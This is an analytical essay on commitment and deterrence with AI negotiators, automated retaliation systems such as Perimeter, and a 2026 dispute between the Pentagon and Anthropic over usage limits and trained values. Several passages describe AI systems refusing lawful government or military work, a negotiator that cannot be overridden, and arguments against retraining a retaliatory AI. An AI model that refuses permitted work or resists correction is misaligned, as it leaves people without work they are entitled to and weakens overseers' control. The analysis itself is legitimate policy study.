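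Some other models are less bleak. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, study commitments that wear off at random and that negotiators can replace. Agreement comes late, after a war of attrition. Dutta (2024), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, finds that bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately, even though both can commit. In Dutta's model, the strength of a commitment depends on the demands. A moderate demand leaves the opponent more room to back down, which weakens the opponent's commitment to fight on. Toughness can therefore backfire by leaving the other side no acceptable way out.

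People may also be less ruthless than these models assume. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlass and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment in which the person receiving an offer could commit in advance to rejecting low ones. Participants used this power, but less aggressively than the theory predicted. A laboratory game has much lower stakes than a naval crisis, so the result may not carry over to diplomats. If it does, a government might value an AI that would press an advantage when its human envoys would not.

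### Whether the opponent can tell what the agent is like

A tough agent improves Tolmar's offer only if Tolmar believes the agent is tough. Averna could announce that its system will never accept less than 0.7, then secretly tell it to accept 0.5 if Tolmar won't offer more. Tolmar can anticipate this and offer 0.5 anyway.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, shows that a contract the opponent cannot see does not work as a commitment if everyone knows both that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of employing an agent and that the principal and the agent have the same preferences about income and effort. These conditions usually do not hold in practice, and Katz shows that terms written only to motivate an agent or share risk with it may then also commit the agent. For example, if Tolmar knew that Averna always paid its envoys by results, it might believe that an envoy was stubborn.

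A similar argument may apply to commercial AI. A supplier that trains a model to be cautious usually does so for its customers in general, without the strait in mind. Tolmar has less reason to suspect a bluff, since Averna did not create the disposition to impress Tolmar. In this case, the training would hurt Averna by making its negotiator's softness believable.

Tolmar may also be able to study the model directly. If Averna uses a publicly sold system, Tolmar can buy access, describe the crisis to it and try thousands of different offers, which it could not do with a human ambassador. The tests would be less informative if Averna had retrained its copy, and secret instructions could also change the system's behaviour. But Averna could not be sure that these changes had removed every tendency Tolmar had found in the public version.

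Secrecy protects a conflict-averse negotiator to some extent. Suppose Tolmar makes the final offer and does not know whether Averna's agent is faithful and will accept no less than 0.5, or averse and will accept as little as 0.3. Tolmar can safely offer 0.5 and keep 0.5. If it offers 0.3, it keeps 0.7 when the agent is averse, but gets a war worth 0.3 when the agent is faithful. The low offer is better for Tolmar only if it thinks the agent is more likely than not to be averse. If it thinks the agent is probably faithful, it offers 0.5, and Averna's averse agent gets the same deal as a faithful one.

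Above that threshold, suspicion alone can start a war. If Tolmar is 60 per cent sure that Averna's system is averse, it makes the low offer. If the system is in fact faithful, it refuses and fights. A government might therefore want to avoid a supplier with a reputation for restraint, even if it had privately checked that its own copy would follow orders. It might also want to announce that it had chosen a tougher supplier, although Tolmar would know that Averna had a reason to say so.

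Averna could try to prove its system's toughness by letting Tolmar inspect it. Besides the system's willingness to fight, an inspection might reveal its weaknesses and the lowest offer it would accept. If that minimum were lower than Averna had claimed, the inspection would help only Tolmar. Even a good result would apply only to the version Tolmar had seen.

### Whether the state can take back control

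A tough agent is also useless if the opponent can bypass it. If Averna's system refuses 0.5 but the ministers can overrule it, Tolmar can wait for the ministers, who will accept. Schelling noticed that the house buyer's bet has this weakness, because the seller could find the person who took the bet and pay them a modest sum to cancel it.

The possibility of secret changes weakens a public commitment but does not always remove its effect. *Competing Vertical Structures* (Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, 1995) models principals who announce their agents' contracts but can always renegotiate them in secret. The announcement can still have some effect, depending on how the agents respond to each other's actions and how directly the opponent's actions affect each principal.

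Dismissing an ambassador attracts attention, but Averna's ministers could rewrite an AI negotiator's instructions in minutes without Tolmar finding out. An AI system is therefore a weak commitment device unless its owner locks those instructions. A lock would prevent the ministers from correcting a mistake, and it would conflict with promises like Admiral Cooper's that humans will always make the final decision. An opponent who believes such a promise will pay more attention to the humans' willingness to fight than to the system's instructions.

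This also limits the harm an averse AI adviser could do. Its advice may influence the ministers, but Tolmar still has to deal with people who bear the real losses and can refuse its offer. The argument for a tougher agent is strongest when an AI can accept a settlement or start a fight before any official steps in.

A negotiator that is too soft may be harder to correct than one that is too tough. The ministers can tell a tough system to accept the next offer, but new instructions may not override a trained disposition to concede. Once such a system offers joint pilotage, Averna is bound in practice, even though the ministers never meant to commit themselves.

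Agents can also commit principals who would rather not be committed. Schelling gives the example of Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese Nationalist leader, who moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, an island close to the Communist-held mainland. The troops could not easily have left under attack, so they would have had to fight, and the United States would probably have had to help them. An uncompromising AI that controlled Averna's drones could similarly commit Averna by sending them where a retreat would look like a defeat.

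### Whether the opponent sends the same kind of agent

Averna gains from a tough agent only while Tolmar's agent will still give way. Human negotiators with a convincing reputation for toughness may be rare, but software is easy to copy. If a supplier sells Averna an uncompromising negotiator, Tolmar may be able to buy the same product or train its own. Like Schelling's two letter writers, both states could act at about the same time, neither knowing what the other had done.

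A lead in AI could give one state the advantage for a while. But that state would have to reveal enough about its system for the opponent to believe in it, which would show the opponent what to copy. The weaker state might yield until it caught up. It might also commit itself without advanced technology by using one of Schelling's tactics, such as placing troops where they could not retreat.

Mutual restraint would be safer. If both states sent agents that treated war as costing 0.3, the bargaining range would run from 0.3 to 0.9. A settlement at the midpoint would still give Averna 0.6, the same as with two faithful agents, and the wider range would leave three times as much room for mistakes about the odds. But Averna could raise its share to 0.7 by switching to a faithful agent, and Tolmar would have the same incentive.

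One possible remedy is a commitment that depends on what the other side commits to. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* treats an agent with irreversible instructions as a commitment device and shows that conditional commitments can lead to efficient outcomes. Averna might instruct its system to accept an even compromise if Tolmar's system had matching instructions, and otherwise to hold out for more. Each state would need to verify the other's instructions and be sure that they would stay in force, so each would have to let the other inspect its negotiator.

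## Does deterrence need a machine that is certain to carry out the threat?

Shooting could no longer undo the boarding by the time Averna's drones held their fire on Friday. Tolmar could have foreseen on Monday that a humane or prudent agent would hold back. If the drones had been certain to fire, the patrol might have stayed away.

This problem is most extreme with nuclear weapons, because a country that has just lost its cities gains nothing by destroying the attacker's. Bernard Brodie, an early theorist of nuclear deterrence, concluded in 1959 that to prevent an attack "the enemy must expect us to be vindictive and irrational if he attacks us." Zagare (2023), who quotes the remark, objects that theories of this kind contradict themselves by assuming that states are rational when being deterred but irrational when deterring others.

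### Intending to do what one should not do

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, turned the problem into a moral one. He imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. Its rival would probably discover a bluff through leaks or spies, so the nation must really intend to retaliate. But retaliating would be wrong, because it would kill millions of innocent people and might even destroy the human race.

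Kavka assumes that when enough lives are at stake, people should do whatever has the best expected consequences, as long as there is only a small risk that they will do something evil as a result. Sincerely intending to retaliate will very probably prevent the attack, in which case nobody retaliates. It can therefore be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to act on.

A good person may be unable to intend to retaliate, because someone who sees conclusive reasons against retaliating cannot rationally intend to do it. Kavka calls such a person "a captive in the prison of his own virtue." To form the intention, they would have to become worse, for example by coming to care more about revenge than about innocent lives. Kavka argues that morality might require people to corrupt themselves like this. He adds that a leader who is already vengeful enough to retaliate might do wrong by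 reforming.

A defender who doesn't want to become vengeful can give control of the retaliation to somebody who already is, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. By Kavka's reasoning about reform, it could be wrong for designers to retrain a retaliatory AI system to be more humane if its threat was all that prevented an attack and the enemy would learn of the change. Kavka expects few real cases to meet all his conditions, because a bluff will usually have a fair chance of working.

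The philosopher David Gauthier defended retaliation itself in "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality" (1984). In MacIntosh's reconstruction of the argument, *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991), a rational agent adopts whichever disposition best serves its aims. A disposition to retaliate deters attacks, so adopting one is rational. Gauthier then claims that an action is rational if it comes from a disposition that was rational to adopt. He concludes that retaliating after a threat has failed is rational, even though by then it does only harm.

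Most of the replies attack this last step. Lewis (1984) argues in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are separate actions, so it can be right to form the intention and wrong to carry it out. MacIntosh reports Mark Vorobej's argument that the best disposition changes once the enemy has attacked. An agent who always adopts the best disposition would then drop the retaliatory one, and an enemy could foresee this. The game theorists Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour think Gauthier's calculation makes sense only if the retaliator has committed itself in advance, so that retaliation is assured.

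Gauthier later gave up much of his own argument. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he proposes that it is rational to honour a commitment only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never made it. Suppose two farmers agree to help each other with the harvest. The farmer who receives help first is still better off after returning it than with no agreement, so keeping the promise is rational. Carrying out a threat that failed to deter is not rational by this test, because it leaves the threatener worse off than if they had said nothing.

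A policy of making threats can still pass the test. A company that always punishes rivals for cutting prices may gain more from the policy than it loses in the occasional price war. But Gauthier concludes that no rational agent can sincerely make an "apocalyptic threat," one that would bring utter disaster on the threatener if it failed, because no policy could bring enough benefit to make up for the disaster. By this standard, Averna could rationally fire on the patrol if its habit of defending tankers had prevented more harm to it than the clash would cause, but it could not rationally start a nuclear exchange that would destroy it.

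A machine that doesn't weigh reasons avoids the difficulty. MacIntosh considers treating a disposition as a mechanism, like a dead man's switch, which acts when its operator no longer can. The owner can then ask whether it is rational to build the mechanism without asking whether the mechanism's behaviour is rational. Dworkin's *Nuclear Intentions* (1985) compares an ordinary deterrent with a "retaliation machine" that launches missiles automatically after an attack. The machine makes the threat more believable and an attack less likely, but nobody can call off the launch if an attack comes.

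Suppose that under human control the chance of an attack is 2 per cent, and the leaders would retaliate half the time. The chance of retaliation is then 1 per cent. A machine that always retaliates lowers that figure only if it reduces the chance of an attack to below 1 per cent, or lower still if a false alarm could trigger it. Dworkin rejects both options because he thinks that using nuclear weapons and threatening to use them are wrong.

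### How likely retaliation has to be

Deterrence does not always require certainty. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from an attack and lose 100 if the victim retaliated. If the chance of retaliation is *p*, the attack is worth 10 − 100*p* on average, which is negative when *p* is above 10 per cent. If the attacker would lose only 12 from retaliation, *p* must be above 83 per cent to make the attack a losing choice. In general, the chance of retaliation must exceed the attacker's gain divided by the attacker's loss.

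The table applies this rule to an attacker who would gain 10. The last column assumes the victim's defences defeat half of all attacks, which halves the expected gain.

| Attacker's loss from retaliation | Chance of retaliation needed | Chance needed if defences stop half of all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 5% |
| 50 | 20% | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 25% |
| 12 | 83% | 42% |
| 8 | No chance is high enough | 63% |

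Reluctance to retaliate weakens small threats most. Suppose Averna's ministers would carry out a threat 95 per cent of the time and a more reluctant AI system would do so 50 per cent of the time. Either would deter an attacker who stood to gain 10 and lose 100, but only the ministers would deter one who stood to gain 10 and lose 12. The threat to fire on a boarding party is probably a small one. If Tolmar values control of a tanker at 10 and a lost patrol boat at 12, and the drones fire three times out of four, Tolmar still gains an average of 1 from each boarding.

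The rule assumes an attacker who cares only about average results. The more an attacker dislikes risk, the smaller the chance of retaliation needed to deter it. Attackers may also expect to lose something by doing nothing. If a leader expects to lose 5 by backing down, perhaps because rivals at home would exploit it, the chance needed rises from 10 to 15 per cent when the loss from retaliation is 100. When that loss is 12, even certain retaliation would not deter the leader. Attackers also act on their own estimate of the chance of retaliation, which may be wrong.

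The comparison between large and small threats also assumes that the agent is equally reluctant to carry out both. A humane agent would hesitate far more over killing millions of people than over sinking a boat. A 50 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation is enough to deter an attack, but if an enemy were sure that an AI system would never launch, the size of the arsenal wouldn't matter. Nobody can be sure how human leaders would behave after an attack, but an enemy might be more certain about an AI system if they could obtain a copy and test it.

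Lewis thought this kind of doubt was enough to deter nuclear attack during the Cold War. A president whose country had just suffered a large nuclear attack would not know how much of the country was left, whether the enemy had more missiles to fire, or whether a counterattack might stop the war, so nobody could be sure that retaliation would be useless. Lewis therefore argued that the United States should intend to retaliate only if it would be right, and that this provided "deterrence galore." Even a strike aimed only at the enemy's unfired missiles would do terrible damage.

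His argument suggests that a state could deter an attack without intending useless revenge, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a restrained system. But he was writing about a superpower with a huge arsenal and a cautious enemy. Averna is only threatening to fire on a patrol boat, so even a little doubt that it would do so could be enough to make the threat fail.

### Leaving something to chance

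States also make threats that they would never deliberately carry out. Schelling explained this with the idea of a "threat that leaves something to chance." *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells his example of two mountain climbers roped together. One climber cannot believably threaten to jump, because both would die. But that climber can move closer to the edge, which makes an accident more likely, and the other may give in before it happens.

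Suppose Averna and Tolmar would each lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, and Averna values control of the strait at 30 while Tolmar values it at 10. Neither would choose war. If Averna puts its forces on an alert that carries a 2 per cent risk of accidental war, each side faces an expected loss of 20. The strait is worth more than that to Averna but less to Tolmar, so Averna would run the risk and Tolmar should back down.

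Brinkmanship of this kind depends on imperfect control. A system that reliably prevented accidents, or calmed every crisis before it got out of hand, would remove the risk that Averna was using to pressure Tolmar. A government that relied on brinkmanship might therefore object even to a restrained AI that never disobeyed an order.

Deterrence can also work by *denial*, convincing an opponent that an attack will fail. Deterrence by *punishment* threatens to hurt the opponent afterwards. If Averna used its drones to block patrol boats from reaching the tankers, it would have less need to threaten revenge. In the table, when the loss is 12, defences that stop half of all attacks reduce the chance of retaliation needed to deter an attack from 83 to 42 per cent.

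A conflict-averse system might also be more willing to carry out a threat to block an attack than a threat to punish one. Blocking a boat protects the tanker, whereas firing after a boarding only punishes the attackers. However, blocking attacks can be expensive, and it may be impossible against a large nuclear attack. Blocking a boat can also lead to a collision or a shot, so a very averse system might refuse to do even that.

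### The Soviet Perimeter system and an American "dead hand"

The Soviet Union came closest to building a retaliation machine. Its Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, it then checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If it didn't, it passed authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker, on the assumption that the leaders were dead.

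Perimeter, as they describe it, ensured that somebody would be able to retaliate. It did not make retaliation certain, because the leadership first had to switch the system on and the officer in the bunker still had to carry out the strike. The system may have made a crisis safer in one respect, since leaders who trust that their country can strike back after their deaths have less reason to launch on an unconfirmed warning.

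Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, proposed that the United States consider a more automatic system because they worried about having too little time to respond to an attack. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive and a submarine-launched missile about 15, but a hypersonic cruise missile might leave only six. The president would choose responses to various kinds of attack in advance, and an AI system would detect an attack, select the matching response and direct the launch. They point out that this goes further than Perimeter because the system would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat.

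Lowther and McGiffin worry that a president might be unable to respond in time, while Kavka's concern is that a good leader would be unwilling to. A state can solve the timing problem and still leave the decision to people if enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. Lowther and McGiffin list this among the alternatives and suggest missiles that move by road and rail, though they object that the country would have to absorb the first strike. They also discuss striking first on warning of an attack, and placing weapons so close to adversaries that they would have just as little time to respond. They do not insist on the AI system, and they acknowledge that AI often fails and that nuclear war offers no repeated trials to learn from.

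The proposal quickly drew comparisons with *Dr. Strangelove*, the 1964 film in which a Soviet doomsday machine destroys the world. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) described it as giving AI control over the launch button. *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) replied within a month that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue."

Schwartz and Horowitz collect the main technical objections. Early-warning systems have raised false alarms, and in 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to report one to his superiors. Biased data can also mislead a system. The Soviet computer program VRYAN estimated the risk of an American first strike, but its operators gave it selective data that tended to confirm their fears. Hacking is another danger. In wargames with officers, officials and academics, many players who could exploit a weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system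 did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack.

These objections are strongest for large nuclear powers. Their threats work even when retaliation is far from certain, so a machine would add little to deterrence, while a single false alarm could kill millions of people. A smaller power that feared losing all its weapons in a first strike would gain more from automation.

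### Do automated threats work better?

No state has openly used an automated launch system to coerce another, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with surveys in Britain. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which President Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. His warning was vague in the first version, but in the second he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. Some respondents read that the decision would remain with Putin, and others that an AI system would launch automatically. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

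The first survey, in September 2023, covered 800 members of the public. After the vague warning, 35 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit nuclear threat of either kind. People who read about the automated system put the chance of a nuclear launch about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. In the automated group, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent in the Putin group.

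This survey's wording favoured automation because one sentence stressed that a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for a second survey of about 1,060 people in February 2024. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in their willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024 the researchers tested the softer wording on 117 members of parliament (MPs), each of whom read both kinds of nuclear threat in random order. On average, the MPs put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon at 34.3 per cent after the vague warning, 38.5 per cent after the ordinary nuclear threat and 39.1 per cent after the automated one. The last two figures are too close to show that automation made the threat more credible. But the MPs were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing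 the line when the threat was automated.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when they could not reason with the decision-maker, or may have thought an automated threat gave them a better excuse for backing down. If the first explanation is right, automation worked by adding uncertainty, much as Schelling's climber does by moving closer to the edge.

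The MPs' answers are the best evidence available on how politicians might react, but they offer only modest support for building such a machine. A real government would have to convince its opponent that the system existed, was switched on and could not be overridden. The survey told respondents these things or left them to assume them. In the first survey, automation also raised the public's estimate of the chance of an accidental launch by more than 13 points, although the MPs showed no significant difference. Fear of an accident might make an opponent back down, but it could also discourage the threatening government from using the system.

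RAND, an American research institute, described an earlier wargame involving automated conventional weapons in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The players played through a future crisis in East Asia, and some tried to show resolve by changing how much autonomy their weapons had. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to escalation that nobody had intended. The RAND researchers also suggested that crewed forces might deter better than uncrewed ones, perhaps because an attacker who kills people can expect a stronger response than one who destroys a drone. A single game can only suggest possibilities, and this one predates today's AI models, but it shows why a government might want automatic weapons but regret using them.

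### Promises to keep humans in control

Schwartz and Horowitz note that China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have all made commitments to limit AI and automation in nuclear command. The best known came on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia, which inherited the Perimeter system, is not among the four. Lowther and McGiffin cite a former commander of Russia's missile forces who said Perimeter had been improved and still worked.

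American law contains a weaker version of the promise. Under the annual defence act that Congress passed in December 2024, it is US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that a human must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A 2023 bill would have gone further by banning federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

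Governments have been less willing to accept outside pressure on the subject. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, and the United States and Russia both voted against it. A state may vote no because it wants to set its own rules or objects to other parts of the text, so a vote against the resolution doesn't mean that the state plans to automate its arsenal. Outsiders can't inspect the software in a country's launch system, so all these promises depend largely on trust.

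The promises suggest that nuclear powers value being able to stop. They have publicly assured each other that a person can call off retaliation. If certain retaliation were all that mattered, they would want their opponents to believe it was unstoppable. Human control gives them a chance to catch a false alarm and lets a leader hold back if retaliation seems pointless.

However, a leader's freedom not to launch is different from an agent's freedom to refuse the leader. The American law protects the human role in carrying out the president's decision, but it gives nobody the right to overrule the president. A government could insist on human control and reject an AI that declined its orders without contradicting itself, because both positions leave the decision to the government.

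The promises also do not prevent AI from influencing the decision. In the RUSI commentary *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, the analyst Leo Keay expects AI to affect nuclear strategy mainly by helping people think through escalation, and argues that human judgement must stay central. Even a president who makes the final choice personally could miss an option that an AI adviser had left out.

Nuclear powers also lose little credibility by promising to keep a human in charge, because a large arsenal can deter an attack even if retaliation is far from certain. These promises do not cover conventional weapons such as Averna's drones. Those weapons threaten smaller losses, so retaliation may have to be almost certain to deter an attack. A government could therefore keep its promise on nuclear weapons and still want drones that always fire.

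## What have governments demanded of AI suppliers?

The United States has told its military AI suppliers to permit every lawful use of their models. In 2026 it blacklisted Anthropic for refusing, and the lawsuits that followed made much of the argument public. Officials objected to contract terms that ruled out certain uses and to the values Anthropic had trained into its model. The US documents cover weapons, surveillance and control of the software. None mentions an AI that declines to make threats or that makes concessions, so any conclusion drawn from them about an AI negotiator is an inference.

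### "Any lawful use"

In the January 2026 memorandum that launched the Pentagon's projects on deterrence and planning, Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." News reports in January and February quoted him as saying that the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." He was referring to the department's talks with Anthropic, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

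This wording gets rid of usage restrictions but not trained dispositions, so Averna's drones could still have held their fire under such a contract.

In a separate order, Hegseth barred the department from using models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and gave officials 90 days to create tests of objectivity, which would be a primary criterion in choosing models. The US Department of War memorandum links this order to diversity programmes and "social ideology," not to caution about war. A test of truthfulness would detect only some kinds of conflict aversion. An adviser that exaggerated the danger of a threat to dissuade a minister from making it would fail, but a negotiator that openly declined to deliver the threat might pass, because it would not have said anything false.

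An "any lawful use" clause also leaves open who decides what is lawful. The UN Charter restricts both the threat and the use of force, so a supplier could accept the clause and still object to an unlawful threat. In practice, the government's lawyers would judge the threat first, probably in secret and in a hurry.

The government can also change some of the rules itself. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban autonomous weapons. The directive is due for revision, and because it is a department policy, not an act of Congress, the Pentagon could rewrite it after a supplier had relied on it in agreeing to any lawful use.

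Two other instructions in the memorandum affect how much a supplier's choices matter. Hegseth wanted the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to check each new version for unwanted dispositions. He also told officials to insist on systems with replaceable parts. If the Pentagon can quickly swap one company's model for another's, it has less reason to keep a model it dislikes.

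### The dispute with Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic's terms for this work were looser than its commercial ones, and by January 2026 they allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

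The Pentagon accepted those two bans for some time. One of its agencies gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Officials identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2026. This is good evidence that a government can work with a supplier that sets limits, though the bans may have restricted the Pentagon little if it had no plans to use Claude for either banned purpose.

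In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models, and the department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent the next three months exchanging emails and draft contract wording with Emil Michael. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI would make possible.

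Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These two threats are hard to reconcile, since the designation would treat Claude as a danger to national security and the compulsion would treat it as essential.

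Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He made the formal designation on 3 March.

Michael had set out the reasons a day earlier in a four-page memorandum. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party." By his account, the risk grew during the talks as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for an "approval role" in operational decisions and attacked the department through the press. Anthropic had also questioned the use of its technology in an operation,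 which led Michael to fear a refusal in "the next fight."

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found little support for some of this. Michael later explained that the "approval role" came from a December meeting where Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic was offering a way around its own rule, but an officer under fire would reasonably see the call as a request for permission. The record does not show whether the executive who asked about the operation was worried about law, morality or Claude's competence. Before the blacklisting, Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

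The government's later conduct also fits poorly with a fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April the White House held talks with Anthropic about its new model, Mythos, and according to news reports, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it. The government may have tolerated a supplier it distrusted because that supplier had the best product, or it may never have distrusted Anthropic as much as it claimed.

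### Contract bans and trained values

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had only a monitor that recorded a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic could not see the scores, and the monitor could not affect what the model did.

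Once Anthropic delivers a Claude model, it cannot access, alter or shut it down, and the model does not change by itself. To replace it, Anthropic has to train a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations. The government eventually backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door. If Averna had bought its system on similar terms, the supplier could not have ordered the drones to hold their fire on Friday, so their inaction would have come from something already in the model.

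Michael separately objected to a supplier's policy preferences being "baked into the model." This is much closer to a complaint about conflict-averse AI, because it concerns a trained disposition. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes how Anthropic trains such preferences. The company has disabled Claude from specific tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons, and trains it to follow a written "constitution" of broader principles, including balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm. A specific prohibition is fairly easy to describe to a buyer and to test, but predicting how a general principle about harm will affect advice on a naval blockade is much harder.

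According to the D.C. Circuit, restrictions in Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. In the clearest case, in 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the California record suggests that the CDC suspected malice or was unhappy with the solution.

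The CDC's experience supports both sides. The agency had the wrong version of the product, and the supplier helped once it learned of the problem. But the refusals surprised a customer doing legitimate work, and a military headquarters might not have time to wait for a fix. One defence AI developer found that language models frequently refuse military questions, and argues that models for military use should refuse none.

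In court the government argued that Anthropic could secretly train its "moral and policy judgments" into a future model, whatever the contract allowed. The California court took this as an admission that Anthropic could not have escaped the blacklisting simply by signing. By the same reasoning, a supplier of conflict-averse AI will not reassure a government that distrusts its values just by accepting "any lawful use."

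The same worry applies to every supplier, however, because all the leading models acquire dispositions in training. A company that has never published its principles may be harder to assess than one that has. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but argued that its lack of trust in Anthropic set the company apart.

### The June 2026 policy on steerability

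National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which the White House issued in June 2026, covers both how AI software behaves and who controls it. It defines *steerability* as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue given objectives. It also bans suppliers from disabling systems and includes a rule on terminating contracts.

The ban on disabling systems addresses Michael's fear of a shutdown in wartime. A supplier like Anthropic could comply easily, since the company already had no means of shutting down the Pentagon's models. The steerability requirement is harder to meet because it concerns what the model has learned to do. Suppose Averna's system declines to make threats at first. It is steerable if it delivers them once an authorised official changes its settings, but not if it goes on declining whatever officials do.

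The definition therefore allows a cautious system as long as the government can make it less cautious. A government could even use steerability to get more restraint, for example by setting an AI negotiator to avoid any step that might lead to war, but it would object to restraint it had not chosen and could not remove.

However, a government that wanted an uncompromising agent to bargain for it, for Schelling's reasons, would have to give up some steerability.

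### Officials or vendors?

The government's main argument is that AI companies should not make decisions about war. Voters choose the president, Congress oversees the armed forces, and courts can punish officials who break the law, but nobody elects the head of an AI company. If each supplier could add its own moral conditions, the country's ability to fight would depend on private companies continuing to agree with its policies. Trump and Hegseth mixed this argument with a good deal of abuse, but it does not depend on the abuse.

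Commanders also need to know in advance what their equipment will do. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the D.C. Circuit in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A company that forbids two uses today may forbid a third next year, after the military has built its plans around the product. The department cannot avoid this risk by using an old version forever, because its adversaries will be using newer ones.

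Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation. In Anthropic's view, a manufacturer does not take over the buyer's decisions by declining to sell a product for a job the product cannot do safely. The manufacturer has usually seen more of the product's failures than the buyer has. Amodei wrote to Michael that the proposed limits came from knowledge of how the models behave, "not second-guessing" the department's expertise.

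Anthropic also pointed out that the Pentagon could buy from another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. The company's lawyer told the judges that a buyer can choose not to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

Anthropic's doubts about reliability should shrink as models improve, and the Pentagon can run its own tests. But Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values," an objection that better models would not remove. Anthropic may be right that surveillance law has fallen behind the technology, but the government can reply that Congress, rather than a vendor, should fill the gap.

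The government's argument justifies refusing to buy Claude. It does less to justify forbidding military contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic, since their use of Claude for non-military work gives the company no say over a war. A fear that contractors' products would bring Claude back into military systems could support a narrower ban.

### Why the two courts disagreed

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations under them in different courts. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation under section 3252, a defence procurement law. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

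The table sets out the main differences between Lin's ruling and the majority's.

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a supply chain risk | An adversary | Any person |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product, even openly and with good intentions |
| Anthropic's power over Claude | It cannot change a model it has delivered | It shapes each new version, which the Pentagon will need |
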